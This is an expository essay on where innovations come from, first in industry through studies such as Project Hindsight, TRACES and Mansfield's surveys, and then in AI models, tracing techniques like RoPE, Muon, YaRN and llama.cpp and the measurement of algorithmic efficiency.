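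TRACES followed some of these histories back to the 1850s. About 70 per cent of the events were nonmission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The usual explanation for the disagreement with Hindsight is therefore the time window, which can be roughly tested with the dates in TRACES. Twenty years before an innovation, 70 per cent of the nonmission events had already happened, but only 38 per cent of the research aimed at a specific application had. Out of 100 events, a 20-year window would therefore include about 21 of the 70 nonmission events, and about 19 of the other 30 if they had the same timing as the applied research. Nonmission research would then account for 53 per cent of the events instead of 70, or somewhat less if development work came later still.

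So the window explains part of the disagreement, but it does not bring the share close to 9 per cent. The choice of innovations probably matters as well. The electron microscope was a new kind of instrument, while the howitzer was an improved version of an existing weapon. TRACES also stopped counting when a product was introduced, so it missed later engineering. Of the events Hindsight counted for the second Minuteman missile, 60 per cent happened after the missile's development had begun.

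The studies also disagree because of how they classified research. Each TRACES team sorted its own events, and it could label the same study of magnetic materials pure or applied depending on whether it considered the physicist's motives or the employer's. Each sponsor also got a result that supported its own spending. The Defense Department's study found that the department had directly paid for 85 per cent of the events behind its new weapons, and the National Science Foundation's found that innovation begins with the kind of research the foundation funds.

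### Asking companies

Tracing a single product takes months, so most later researchers used questionnaires. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed 76 large American companies in seven industries. He asked their heads of research and development (R&D) what proportion of the products and processes the companies introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been delayed by at least a year, or never developed, without academic research from the previous 15 years. The average across the industries was 11 per cent of products and 9 per cent of processes.

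The industries differed widely:

| Industry | Products that needed recent academic research | Processes that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 29% |
| Instruments | 16% | 2% |
| Metals | 13% | 12% |
| Information processing | 11% | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 3% |
| Chemicals | 4% | 2% |
| Oil | 1% | 1% |

For a further 8 per cent of products and 6 per cent of processes, the academic work gave the companies very substantial help, though they could have managed without it. Including these would raise the totals to 19 and 15 per cent. Mansfield (1998) repeated the survey with 77 companies, covering 1986 to 1994. More than 10 per cent of products and processes again depended on recent academic research, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*.

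Asking about delay addresses one problem with dividing credit, because it excludes discoveries that somebody else would have made a few months later. For the innovations that did count, the companies believed they would have needed at least nine more years on average without the academic work. These are guesses about what would have happened, made by executives who may know their own department's work much better than the papers it relied on.

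Mansfield compares his results with an earlier study of 121 innovations from 1953 to 1973, which found that only about 7 per cent were based on inventions conceived at universities. Much of the gap between that figure and Mansfield's 11 per cent could come from the different questions the studies asked. Universities often supply a theory or measuring instrument that a company needs to make an invention itself. Mansfield's figure includes such contributions because he asked what would have been missing without academic research, while the earlier study counted only inventions conceived at universities.

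Neither figure measures the whole contribution of formal research, because both leave out research inside companies. Mansfield surveyed the heads of R&D departments, but his results don't show whether those departments or engineers in factories developed the other 89 per cent of the new products. The formal share in his sample could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 100 per cent.

Mansfield also estimated that academic research earned society a return of 28 per cent a year. He calculated this by comparing the world as it was with one in which all academic research stopped and nobody did similar work elsewhere. The 28 per cent is therefore an average, and would overstate the return on an extra dollar if universities fund the most promising projects first.

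*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used a 1994 survey of R&D managers in American manufacturing to study what industrial laboratories get from universities and government institutes. Nearly 1,500 companies responded, according to a summary by INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal (*Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study*, 2002). In 26 of 34 industries, at least half of the respondents considered some field of public research at least moderately important to their work. But when they named sources outside the laboratory for new project ideas, 90 per cent listed customers and 74 per cent listed their own company's manufacturing operations.

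This is evidence that people outside research set many of the problems, but not that they also solve them, since R&D departments carried out the projects in the survey. Hindsight had found a similar pattern among weapons, where over 85 per cent of the technology events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. A larger research staff in such an industry could run short of customers' problems to work on, unless many were already waiting to be solved.

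The managers also described how universities helped. *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh, 2001), a talk about the same survey, put the use of research findings in American manufacturing at 29 per cent, new instruments and techniques at 22 per cent, and prototypes at only 8 per cent. University research helped companies finish existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones. Companies learned of it mostly through publications, conversations and conferences, while patents and licences were important mainly in the drug industry. Counting licensed inventions would therefore miss most of what companies take from universities.

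Walsh acknowledged that the survey measured the flow of new research, not the accumulated stock. A manager may remember a useful paper from last year but is unlikely to list calculus or the theory of electric circuits, however much the project depends on them. Mansfield's 15-year limit excludes the same knowledge by design. Both surveys therefore underestimate what industry owes to research over the long run. This matters less for a forecast of the next few years, because additional researchers cannot add to what people discovered decades ago.

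Later work looked at inventions from any source outside the company, not just universities. Arora, Cohen and Walsh (2016), in *The Acquisition and Commercialization of Invention in American Manufacturing*, found that 16 per cent of manufacturers had introduced a product new to their industry between 2007 and 2009. Of these innovators, 49 per cent had got the invention behind their most important new product from outside. Customers were the most common outside source, but inventions from specialists such as universities, independent inventors and research contractors tended to be worth more. These figures don't show how much came from formal research, because an outside supplier may have a large laboratory and an inside invention may come from a mechanic. They do suggest that customers account for a larger share of inventions than of the value of those inventions.

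The largest apparent share of innovation without research comes from European company surveys. The Community Innovation Survey, a standard questionnaire for companies across the European Union, asks whether they have introduced a new or improved product or process and whether they do R&D. *Neglected Innovators* (Arundel, Bordoy and Kanerva, 2008) reports that roughly half of innovative companies do no R&D of their own. But the surveys count a product as an innovation if it is new to the company, even when a competitor already sells it. A bakery that buys a computer-controlled oven counts as an innovator, although the oven's manufacturer may have spent years on research. Each company also counts once, so the bakery affects the result as much as a drug company with thousands of scientists. Companies without R&D can therefore make up half of all innovative companies while producing far less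 than half of the innovation.

### Improvements from production and use

Researchers have to look inside factories to find improvements that nobody would report as innovations. For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) used the records of rayon plants owned by the American chemical company DuPont to work out which technical changes had lowered the cost of a pound of rayon. He separated major changes from minor ones and found that the minor changes together saved more.

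The size of a change doesn't show whether it came from research. A company laboratory can supply a small improvement, and a plant engineer can suggest a large one. Minor changes may also run out. Once workers have adjusted the speed, temperature and layout of a spinning machine, they may need a new kind of machine before they can find many more savings. In that case, counting savings means crediting mostly the minor changes, even though the major ones made them possible. DuPont's plants also produced much the same material for many years, which gave their staff unusual opportunities to refine the process.

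The best-known evidence for learning by doing is a pattern that Wright (1936) described in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*. Each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent. In a simple version of this learning curve, the cost of the nth unit is

cost of the first unit × n^(−b),

where a 20 per cent fall per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work. The second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The thousandth takes about 10,800, so almost nine tenths of the labour has disappeared. If all of this came from practice on the production line, most of the improvement would have happened without any researchers.

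The curve does not establish that practice caused the fall in cost. If a factory's production has long been growing steadily and its cumulative output doubles every two years, a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling is indistinguishable from a fall of about 11 per cent a year. A research department that found new savings of 11 per cent a year would produce the same curve, even if nobody on the production line learned anything. Costs can also fall because larger factories can use bigger machines and buy materials at lower prices. Lower costs can themselves increase output, since they allow a company to cut its prices and sell more aircraft.

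A forecast depends on which explanation is right. If research caused the fall in costs, more researchers could speed it up, but if practice did, they would have no effect until the company also built more aircraft. Telling the two apart requires a case in which experience grows while the other causes stay constant, or the reverse.

*The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) describes the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour of work rose by nearly 2 per cent a year, or about a third in total. New machinery therefore cannot be the main explanation, though new methods learned from elsewhere or harder work could have contributed. The rise was also much slower than industries with active research often achieve. Practice evidently can raise productivity by itself, but one ironworks cannot establish how much of a typical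 learning curve practice explains.

Users of a product also invent improvements to it. In *The Dominant Role of Users in the Scientific Instrument Innovation Process*, von Hippel (1976) found that users had invented, prototyped and tested about 80 per cent of the improvements he studied in instruments such as the electron microscope before any manufacturer did. A count of inventions from manufacturers' laboratories alone would have missed most of these improvements.

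But the users of scientific instruments are often scientists. A physicist who modifies a microscope for an experiment is both a user and a researcher. Much of the 80 per cent that von Hippel attributes to users rather than manufacturers may therefore have come from formal research. His result is stronger evidence against looking only at manufacturers than against the importance of research.

### Which results apply to AI

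None of these studies reports a formal share in the sense that the models need. The nearest thing to a common scale is to ask what each percentage is a percentage of:

| Study | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | New ideas behind 20 military systems, mostly since 1945 | 9% science, 91% technology |
| TRACES | Events behind five civilian innovations, since the 1850s | About 70% research without a practical aim |
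| Mansfield | New products of large companies, using research from the previous 15 years | 11% needed academic research |
| Arora, Cohen and Walsh | Most important new product of each innovating manufacturer | 49% invented outside the company |
| European innovation surveys | Companies with a new product or process | Roughly half had no R&D of their own |
| Von Hippel | Improvements to scientific instruments | About 80% invented by users |

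Hindsight's method suits AI well because a new AI model, like a new missile, combines many separate advances and has an obvious predecessor to compare it with. But the method requires access to commercial secrets. The Defense Department used mostly its own staff because it expected companies to withhold these secrets from outside investigators. An outsider tracing a secret AI training method would have the same problem. They would probably find more of the published techniques than the unpublished ones, and so would overstate the contribution of universities.

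The choice of time window would also matter. A 20-year limit applied to an AI system from 2026 excludes the 1980s work on training neural networks that today's systems still depend on. A historian of AI should include that work, but a forecaster who wants to know what recent research has added has good reason to leave it out.

AI may have more in common with Mansfield's drug industry, where companies build directly on new scientific results, than with his information processing industry, which consisted of computer companies of the 1970s and 1980s. Mansfield found that much of the difference between industries reflected how heavily companies invested in research. For each additional percentage point of sales spent on R&D, the proportion of products that needed recent academic research was about 2.2 points higher. A company that spent 5 per cent of its sales on R&D would be expected to need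 such research for about 18 per cent of its products. For a company that spent half its sales on R&D, as a young AI company might, the same relationship gives an impossible 116 per cent, so we can infer little from the sample about companies that research so intensively. Even within the sample, R&D spending explained only a tenth of the variation between companies.

Factory evidence is harder to apply to AI. A rayon plant could refine one process for decades, whereas an AI company may replace a model within a year. It is also unclear what counts as a unit of production. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the number of copies is a poor measure of experience. Training runs are a better counterpart to aircraft, but researchers plan many of them as experiments, so practice and research are almost impossible to separate. The clearest parallel is running models for customers, where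 engineers handle huge numbers of similar requests and can keep much of their software when the model changes. Even there, the number of requests has grown alongside research staff and computing power, so the objection to Wright's curve still applies.

User innovation may be more common in AI than in most of the industries above. Someone with a new way of wording instructions to a model can test it in minutes and share it for free, while building an improvement to an electron microscope requires a workshop. But most users of a commercial model cannot change how the company trains it, and those who can are usually its employees. When a researcher at an AI company uses its model to write code and finds a way to make the model more reliable, she is both a user and a formal researcher, like the physicists von Hippel studied.

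## Where the techniques in AI systems came from

Outsiders can apply Project Hindsight's method of working backwards to an AI system whose developers explain how they built it. One example is Trinity Large, a language model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download those numbers. The company Arcee AI and two partners trained it on 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites a source for nearly every major part, and most of the parts came from outside the project.

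### The main parts of a language model

Trinity is a transformer, a neural network that interprets each token by comparing it with other tokens in the text, a process called attention. A university group in Montreal added attention to a translation system in 2014, and in 2017 a team at Google published a design that relied on it almost entirely. This design let computers process all the tokens of a training text at once. OpenAI used it for the first GPT model a year later, and it soon became standard. The original experiments were small. Barnett (2025) notes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that Google's team ran all of them on one machine with eight chips.

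During training, an optimiser sets how much each parameter changes. For about a decade, the usual choice was Adam, which takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent corrections have been large. Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto published it in 2014. Three years later, two researchers at the University of Freiburg improved the way it gradually shrinks parameters, and their version, AdamW, became the default. Both spread through free programming libraries, where switching optimisers takes a line of code.

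Attention alone ignores word order. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) encode it by rotating pairs of numbers in each token's representation by angles proportional to the token's position. The comparison between two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart they are. Jianlin Su, who worked at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, developed the idea on his blog in early 2021 and then published a paper with colleagues. Volunteers at EleutherAI, an open research group organised on a chat server, tested RoPE and built it into their model. Google and Meta later adopted RoPE, and Trinity uses it in three of every four layers.

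Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. A model compares tokens using many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head normally has its own set of stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In grouped-query attention, several heads share a set. If 64 heads share eight sets, the stored data shrinks by seven eighths. Google researchers published the method in May 2023 as a compromise between ordinary attention and an earlier Google design in which all heads share one set. Meta used it in its largest Llama 2 model two months later.

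A mixture of experts divides part of the network into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Trinity Large therefore uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and a Google team made them work in very large language models in 2017. Arcee follows a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024.

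Some experts receive too many tokens and others too few. To correct this, DeepSeek gives each expert a bonus that makes the model more or less likely to choose it. The bonus rises or falls by a fixed amount after every training step. Arcee's first runs of Trinity Large became unstable, and the team suspected that the fixed amount kept the bonuses from settling. They replaced it with an adjustment that shrinks as the imbalance shrinks. With their settings, an expert that gets 10 per cent too few tokens receives about a fifth of the maximum adjustment. The final run had no sudden jumps in error, but Arcee had also taken other steps to stabilise it, so the run does not show how much the new rule helped.

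Some of Arcee's repairs were too minor for a research paper. Trinity splits long numbers into groups of three digits, because a 2024 study found that this helps language models with arithmetic. At first the team did this with a published text-matching pattern, which took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits. They rewrote it as three simpler steps that split numbers the same way. Few companies would report such a repair, but a training run could lose a lot of time without it.

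FlashAttention makes attention faster without changing its result. For a text of 8,000 tokens, attention computes scores for up to 64 million pairs of tokens. A simple program writes all the scores to the chip's main memory and reads them back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works in blocks small enough for the faster memory next to the processor and never stores the full table of scores. Researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published it in 2022 with free code. Two Google researchers had shown about half a year earlier that attention doesn't need to store the full table. Barnett lists both papers among the sources of Meta's Llama 3.

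Reinforcement learning from human feedback, another widespread technique, is mostly used after the main training run and helped turn text predictors into assistants. It had academic forerunners. In 2008, for example, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had people teach a program to play Tetris by grading its moves. OpenAI and DeepMind published a version for modern neural networks in 2017. OpenAI then applied it to writing summaries and following instructions, and other companies adopted it after ChatGPT succeeded.

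Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed to adapt a finished model. It leaves each large table of parameters unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables. Training changes only the thin tables. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables with a width of eight contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many. Microsoft researchers published LoRA in 2021. It became popular with hobbyists because they could adapt a fairly large model on a single graphics card.

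Tracing a different model would produce a different list. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses no position encoding and replaces most standard attention layers with a kind that needs less computation, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). A trace of K3 would therefore omit RoPE, even though RoPE helped earlier models succeed.

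### An optimiser from a public contest

Arcee trained Trinity with an optimiser called Muon instead of AdamW. Muon came from the NanoGPT speed-run, a public contest that the programmer Keller Jordan started in 2024. Prime Intellect, one of Arcee's partners, describes it as a competition to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model as efficiently as possible. In the main version, people race to reach a fixed prediction accuracy. The record has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2, according to varunneal, who blogs about the contest. AI agents now take part too.

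Most of a language model's parameters form matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each training step, an optimiser computes a correction for every matrix. A correction changes the matrix more strongly in some directions than in others, and these strengths are called singular values. The optimiser Muon averages recent corrections into a matrix M = U S Vᵀ, where U and V describe the directions and S contains the strengths. It then applies U Vᵀ, which keeps the directions but gives them all a strength of 1. A correction with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would otherwise act almost entirely in its strongest direction, but Muon gives all three equal weight. Computing U, S and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates U Vᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

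*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimiser made the record for training the small language model 1.35 times faster. It also cut the record for a small image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one chip. Jordan considers contests better evidence than papers, and wrote of new optimisers, "I only trust speedruns." One reason to agree is that researchers writing a paper have little incentive to tune the rival method as carefully as their own, while contestants gain from improving whichever method holds the record.

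The contest did not establish that Muon would work in large models. In February 2025, Moonshot reported that Muon needed two changes for larger training runs. According to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*, Moonshot added weight decay, which gradually shrinks parameters, and adjusted the size of the updates. The company then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the contest model. Attention scores tend to grow during training with Muon, which can make training unstable. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced QK-clip, which scales down the parameters behind any score that exceeds a limit. Each score is the product of two vectors, a query and a key. If the largest score is 200 and the limit is 100, for example, multiplying the parameters that produce each vector by about 0.71 halves the score.

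Other companies soon followed. DeepSeek trained its V4 models with Muon, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that uses both Muon and QK-clip. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), published recipes for large open models have largely converged on Muon for matrix parameters. The same paper shows that an earlier mathematical guarantee for Muon with ordinary weight decay was wrong, so companies were using Muon before theorists had settled why it works.

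Muon counts as an innovation from outside formal research because it came out of a contest among volunteers, but it also drew on formal research. NVIDIA places Muon in the same family as Shampoo, an older optimiser that Google researchers helped to develop, and two of Muon's seven authors, Laker Newhouse and Jeremy Bernstein, were at MIT. Moonshot's researchers then did the work needed to use it on large models. One of them, Jianlin Su, the inventor of RoPE, wrote the company's explanation of why it chose Muon.

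A commenter on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20 in 3 months* doubted that the contest matters much for advanced AI, comparing it to hobbyists finding better ways to grow common bacteria, which would be unlikely to advance biology as a whole. Muon is a clear counterexample, but it was only one of many records. *Spectral Lens* (2026) also lists a better-tuned learning rate and the addition of RoPE, which improved the contest model but were not new to the field. Muon's success is therefore weak evidence about the value of a typical record.

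### Discoveries by hobbyists and players

A model's context is the amount of text it can process at once. In early 2023, Meta's Llama models had a context of about 2,000 tokens and performed badly on anything longer, because their training had not included the RoPE angles of later positions. A hobbyist called kaiokendev found that compressing the positions could extend the context. If a program divides every position by four, token 8,000 gets the angles of token 2,000, which were included in training. Researchers at Meta published the same idea at about the same time, and *YaRN* (2023), a paper on context extension, describes the two discoveries as concurrent.

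Dividing every position by four also makes it harder for a model to tell neighbouring tokens apart. At the end of June 2023, a user called bloc97 posted a solution on a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home. In RoPE, the ith pair of numbers rotates by

base^(−2(i−1)/d)

radians per token, where d is the number of values that RoPE rotates in each head and the base is normally 10,000. The first pair rotates fastest, by one radian per token, and registers small differences in position. The last pair rotates very slowly and registers long distances. If d is 128, raising the base to about 40,900 slows the last pair to a quarter of its original speed and leaves the first pair unchanged. The model can then handle a longer text and still distinguish neighbouring words.

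Programmers tested the idea within weeks. In *llama: implement YaRN RoPE scaling*, cebtenzzre (2023) proposed adding improved versions to llama.cpp, a free program for running language models. cebtenzzre measured a perplexity of 10.39 with compressed positions and 7.03 with a version of bloc97's method (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). But bloc97's original method didn't work when people trained the model further, and cebtenzzre considered models with such training far superior. Others in the same online discussions developed versions that avoided this problem, which led to the YaRN paper at the end of August. DeepSeek later used YaRN to lengthen the context of its V3 model.

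Users also found that models do better on hard problems when they write out their steps. Gwern, an independent writer, traces this to July 2020, when people were experimenting with GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface and AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong. Users then wrote a dialogue in which a character solved the problem one step at a time, and the model often got the answer right. Gwern publicised the discovery at the time, so he isn't a neutral witness. Google published the best-known paper on the technique, which it called chain-of-thought prompting, in January 2022. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, considers it worrying for AI safety that researchers took about a year and a half to recognise what a publicly released model could do.

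Being first does not prove that the players influenced later models. DeepMind researchers had already trained networks to write out explanations for mathematics problems in 2017, and Gwern himself says that several groups rediscovered the technique after the players did. If Google's researchers learned nothing from the players, AI companies would have adopted the technique just as soon without them. Muon and YaRN are stronger cases because companies adopted and cited these particular methods.

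The program llama.cpp is an innovation from outside formal research. Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released it in March 2023, two weeks after Meta announced the first Llama models, and it allowed people to run them on an ordinary laptop. It does this partly by quantization, which means storing parameters with less precision. An early format groups the parameters in blocks of 32, stores each parameter as a 4-bit number, and adds one 16-bit number that sets the scale for the block. This takes an average of 4.5 bits per parameter instead of 16. A model with seven billion parameters shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.9 but loses some accuracy. Volunteers later designed formats that use more bits where rounding reduces accuracy most.

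Quantization existed before Gerganov's program. Universities and companies had published methods for language models in 2022, and Barnett's list includes two papers on 8-bit numbers from that year. Gerganov and his volunteers contributed a program that worked on cheap hardware, along with formats suited to it. That counts as practical innovation even if a research journal would regard little of it as new.

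### Sorting the cases

The table assigns each technique to the people who first made it work in roughly its present form:

| Technique | Origin | Category | What it owes to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Published company research | Attention came from a university |
| Adam | Amsterdam and Toronto, 2014 | University | Freiburg researchers improved it |
| RoPE | Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 | Published company research | Volunteers helped it spread |
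| Grouped-query attention | Google, 2023 | Published company research | Earlier work at Google |
| Mixture of experts in language models | Google, 2017 | Published company research | The basic idea came from universities in 1991 |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and Buffalo, 2022 | University | Google had published a related method |
| Learning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Published company research | Universities had tried simpler versions |
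| LoRA | Microsoft, 2021 | Published company research | Hobbyists helped it spread |
| Faster splitting of long numbers | Arcee, by 2026 | Company engineering, normally unpublished | The rule for splitting numbers came from a research paper |
| Muon | NanoGPT speed-run, 2024 | Outside research | MIT researchers took part, and Moonshot adapted it |
| Raising the RoPE base | Reddit, 2023 | Outside research | It built on RoPE and compressed positions |
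| Step-by-step prompting | GPT-3 users, 2020 | Outside research | Companies later tested it and trained models to do it |
| llama.cpp and its formats | Volunteers, 2023 | Outside research | Universities and companies had studied quantization |

These 13 cases are illustrative rather than a representative sample. Four come from outside research because reported discoveries of that kind were deliberately included, and the one engineering entry is there only because Arcee happened to describe its repair. The table also gives the transformer the same weight as a faster way of splitting numbers, although nearly all the other entries would be useless without the transformer or something like it.

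The last column shows why even a single innovation is hard to classify with confidence. Crediting whoever had the basic idea would move mixture of experts from companies to universities, and crediting whoever made the technique work in a trillion-parameter model would move Muon from the contest to Moonshot. Classifying innovations by the inventor's later employer would credit Jordan's and Gerganov's work to industry, because OpenAI later hired Jordan and Gerganov founded a company around his project.

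Work published in papers is better documented than informal work. A paper has a date and a list of authors, and other researchers can cite it for decades. The contest's archive lists Muon as the third record, but *Spectral Lens* points out that the archive has no log of that run. Forum posts can disappear, and their authors often use pseudonyms. Engineers who repair a company's software may leave only a line in a private code archive.

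### Larger counts

Universities write most AI papers, while companies build most of the leading models. Poleg, in *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, finds that only a small minority of indexed AI papers in 2025 still had at least one author who listed a company affiliation. The share written entirely by companies must be smaller. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* finds that almost 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 came from industry.

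Neither figure measures who invents the techniques. Most papers never affect a widely used system, and a company can build a leading model largely from other people's ideas. Barnett's list is better evidence, because it contains 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used or cited as inspiration. Barnett attributes 29 of them to industry and seven, or 19 per cent, to universities. He warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and DeepSeek supplied five of the 17 innovations listed for its model. Without those five, the university share would be 23 per cent.

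The seven academic innovations include two of the four methods for preparing data, but only one of the nine for spreading a training run across many chips. Methods of the second kind are hard to test without many chips. These counts are too small to be more than suggestive. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, so money alone does not explain industry's lead. However, his estimates cover only published experiments, and failed attempts may have used much more computation. Among the innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

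Barnett classifies each innovation as either academic or industrial, even when people from both worked on it, and has no category for outsiders. For example, he assigns one of the quantization papers to industry, although its lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who also worked with Meta. His list omits YaRN, even though DeepSeek used it. It includes raising the RoPE base, but he credits that to a Meta paper from September 2023, about three months after bloc97 described a version of it on Reddit. Meta's researchers may have found it independently, and they tested it much more thoroughly. Adding YaRN and reclassifying the RoPE change would give outsiders two innovations out of 37, or about 5 per cent.

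*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies by how often the ten largest publicly documented language models used their innovations. Google came first, and the models used OpenAI's innovations about a third as often as Google's. The study credited each innovation to the earliest publication found through citations. This method credits Google with step-by-step prompting because AI Dungeon players, who used it earlier, did not write a paper about it.

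Industry's lead had been growing for years by then. In a 2023 *Science* article, which Eastwood summarises in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70 per cent of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in private industry, compared with 20 per cent two decades earlier. Companies produced the year's largest AI model 96 per cent of the time, and their models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Universities and companies had roughly equal shares of drug research, by contrast. Thompson explained that universities can identify new drug targets at a reasonable cost and leave clinical trials to companies, while AI research is harder to divide because new functions have to build on an entire existing model.

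Patents are a detailed but incomplete record of AI techniques. An inventor has to describe a technique in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the description normally becomes public after 18 months. However, Alderucci, Baviskar and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand*, found that many AI patents are in categories for other products, such as tractors, so a search limited to the official AI category would miss most of them. The researchers trained software to recognise AI patents from their text, but this method can't find innovations that nobody patented. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, similarly warn that papers and patents may not capture key parts of AI research. A patent on a smarter tractor also covers an application of AI, and the underlying methods may have come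 from published papers.

### Techniques that companies keep secret

Since about 2022, leading laboratories have published much less about how they build their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and structure and described its training data. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the size, hardware, data and training methods, citing competition and safety. Barnett therefore had to study open models, and he acknowledges that this leaves out innovations from closed systems at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

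An invented example shows how secrecy can distort a count. Suppose that universities make 20 of every 100 innovations, company researchers 50, company engineers 20 and outsiders 10. Universities and outsiders publish everything, while companies disclose only two of the engineers' innovations. The public record then depends on how much company researchers publish:

| Origin | True share | Recorded share if companies publish all their research | Recorded share if they publish 40% of it |
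|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 20% | 24% | 38% |
| Company researchers | 50% | 61% | 38% |
| Company engineers | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Outsiders | 10% | 12% | 19% |

When companies stop publishing, universities and outsiders appear to become more important, even though everyone is inventing the same things as before. The formal share, which combines universities and company researchers, appears to fall from 85 to 77 per cent. Both figures are still above the true 70 per cent because engineering is even less visible than secret research. Secrecy about research therefore lowers the estimated formal share, while missing records of engineering raise it, and we can't tell by how much without access to company records.

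Secrecy can also make the wrong organisation look like the source of an innovation. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the full method. DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for a similar model four months later. A historian relying on technical papers would credit much of this advance to DeepSeek and could not tell how closely its method resembled OpenAI's.

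Users can keep their innovations secret too. Hobbyists who run open models often share their improvements, but a bank that finds a better way to check a model's answers has little reason to tell its competitors. Most public examples of user innovation therefore come from hobbyists, and they may be a poor guide to what businesses discover in their daily use of AI.

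## How much of the measured progress each innovation explains

Researchers can weigh techniques by the training compute they save instead of counting them. They pick a level of performance, then divide the compute an older method needs to reach it by the compute a newer method needs. If the old method takes 100 units and the new one takes 25, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

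*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this method to image recognition. Its target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network whose success in 2012 set off a wave of interest in the field. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the test photographs. Training compute is the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the collection. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached the same accuracy with 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations in each pass, so it used 44 times less compute. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so it used only about four times less compute.

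A 44-fold gain over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have produced an 11-fold gain in the same time. But the 44-fold figure depends on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' training steps shrink more smoothly over time, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

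Retraining every old language model would cost too much, so most researchers infer efficiency from models already released. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of them. They estimated that pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text, became about three times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold.

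Ho has since criticised this estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). With updated data, the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The statistical model also assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software, the model cannot properly separate the effects of compute and software. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

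A simpler approach is to draw a line through the models that reached a given level with the least compute. With few models, this can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would rise more than 200-million-fold in a year.

Later estimates also cover post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures for the whole development process, 3.5-fold a year from a 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues and tenfold a year from Ho. Epoch AI lists the Whitfill paper's estimate as threefold. Ho describes his figure as a best guess, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

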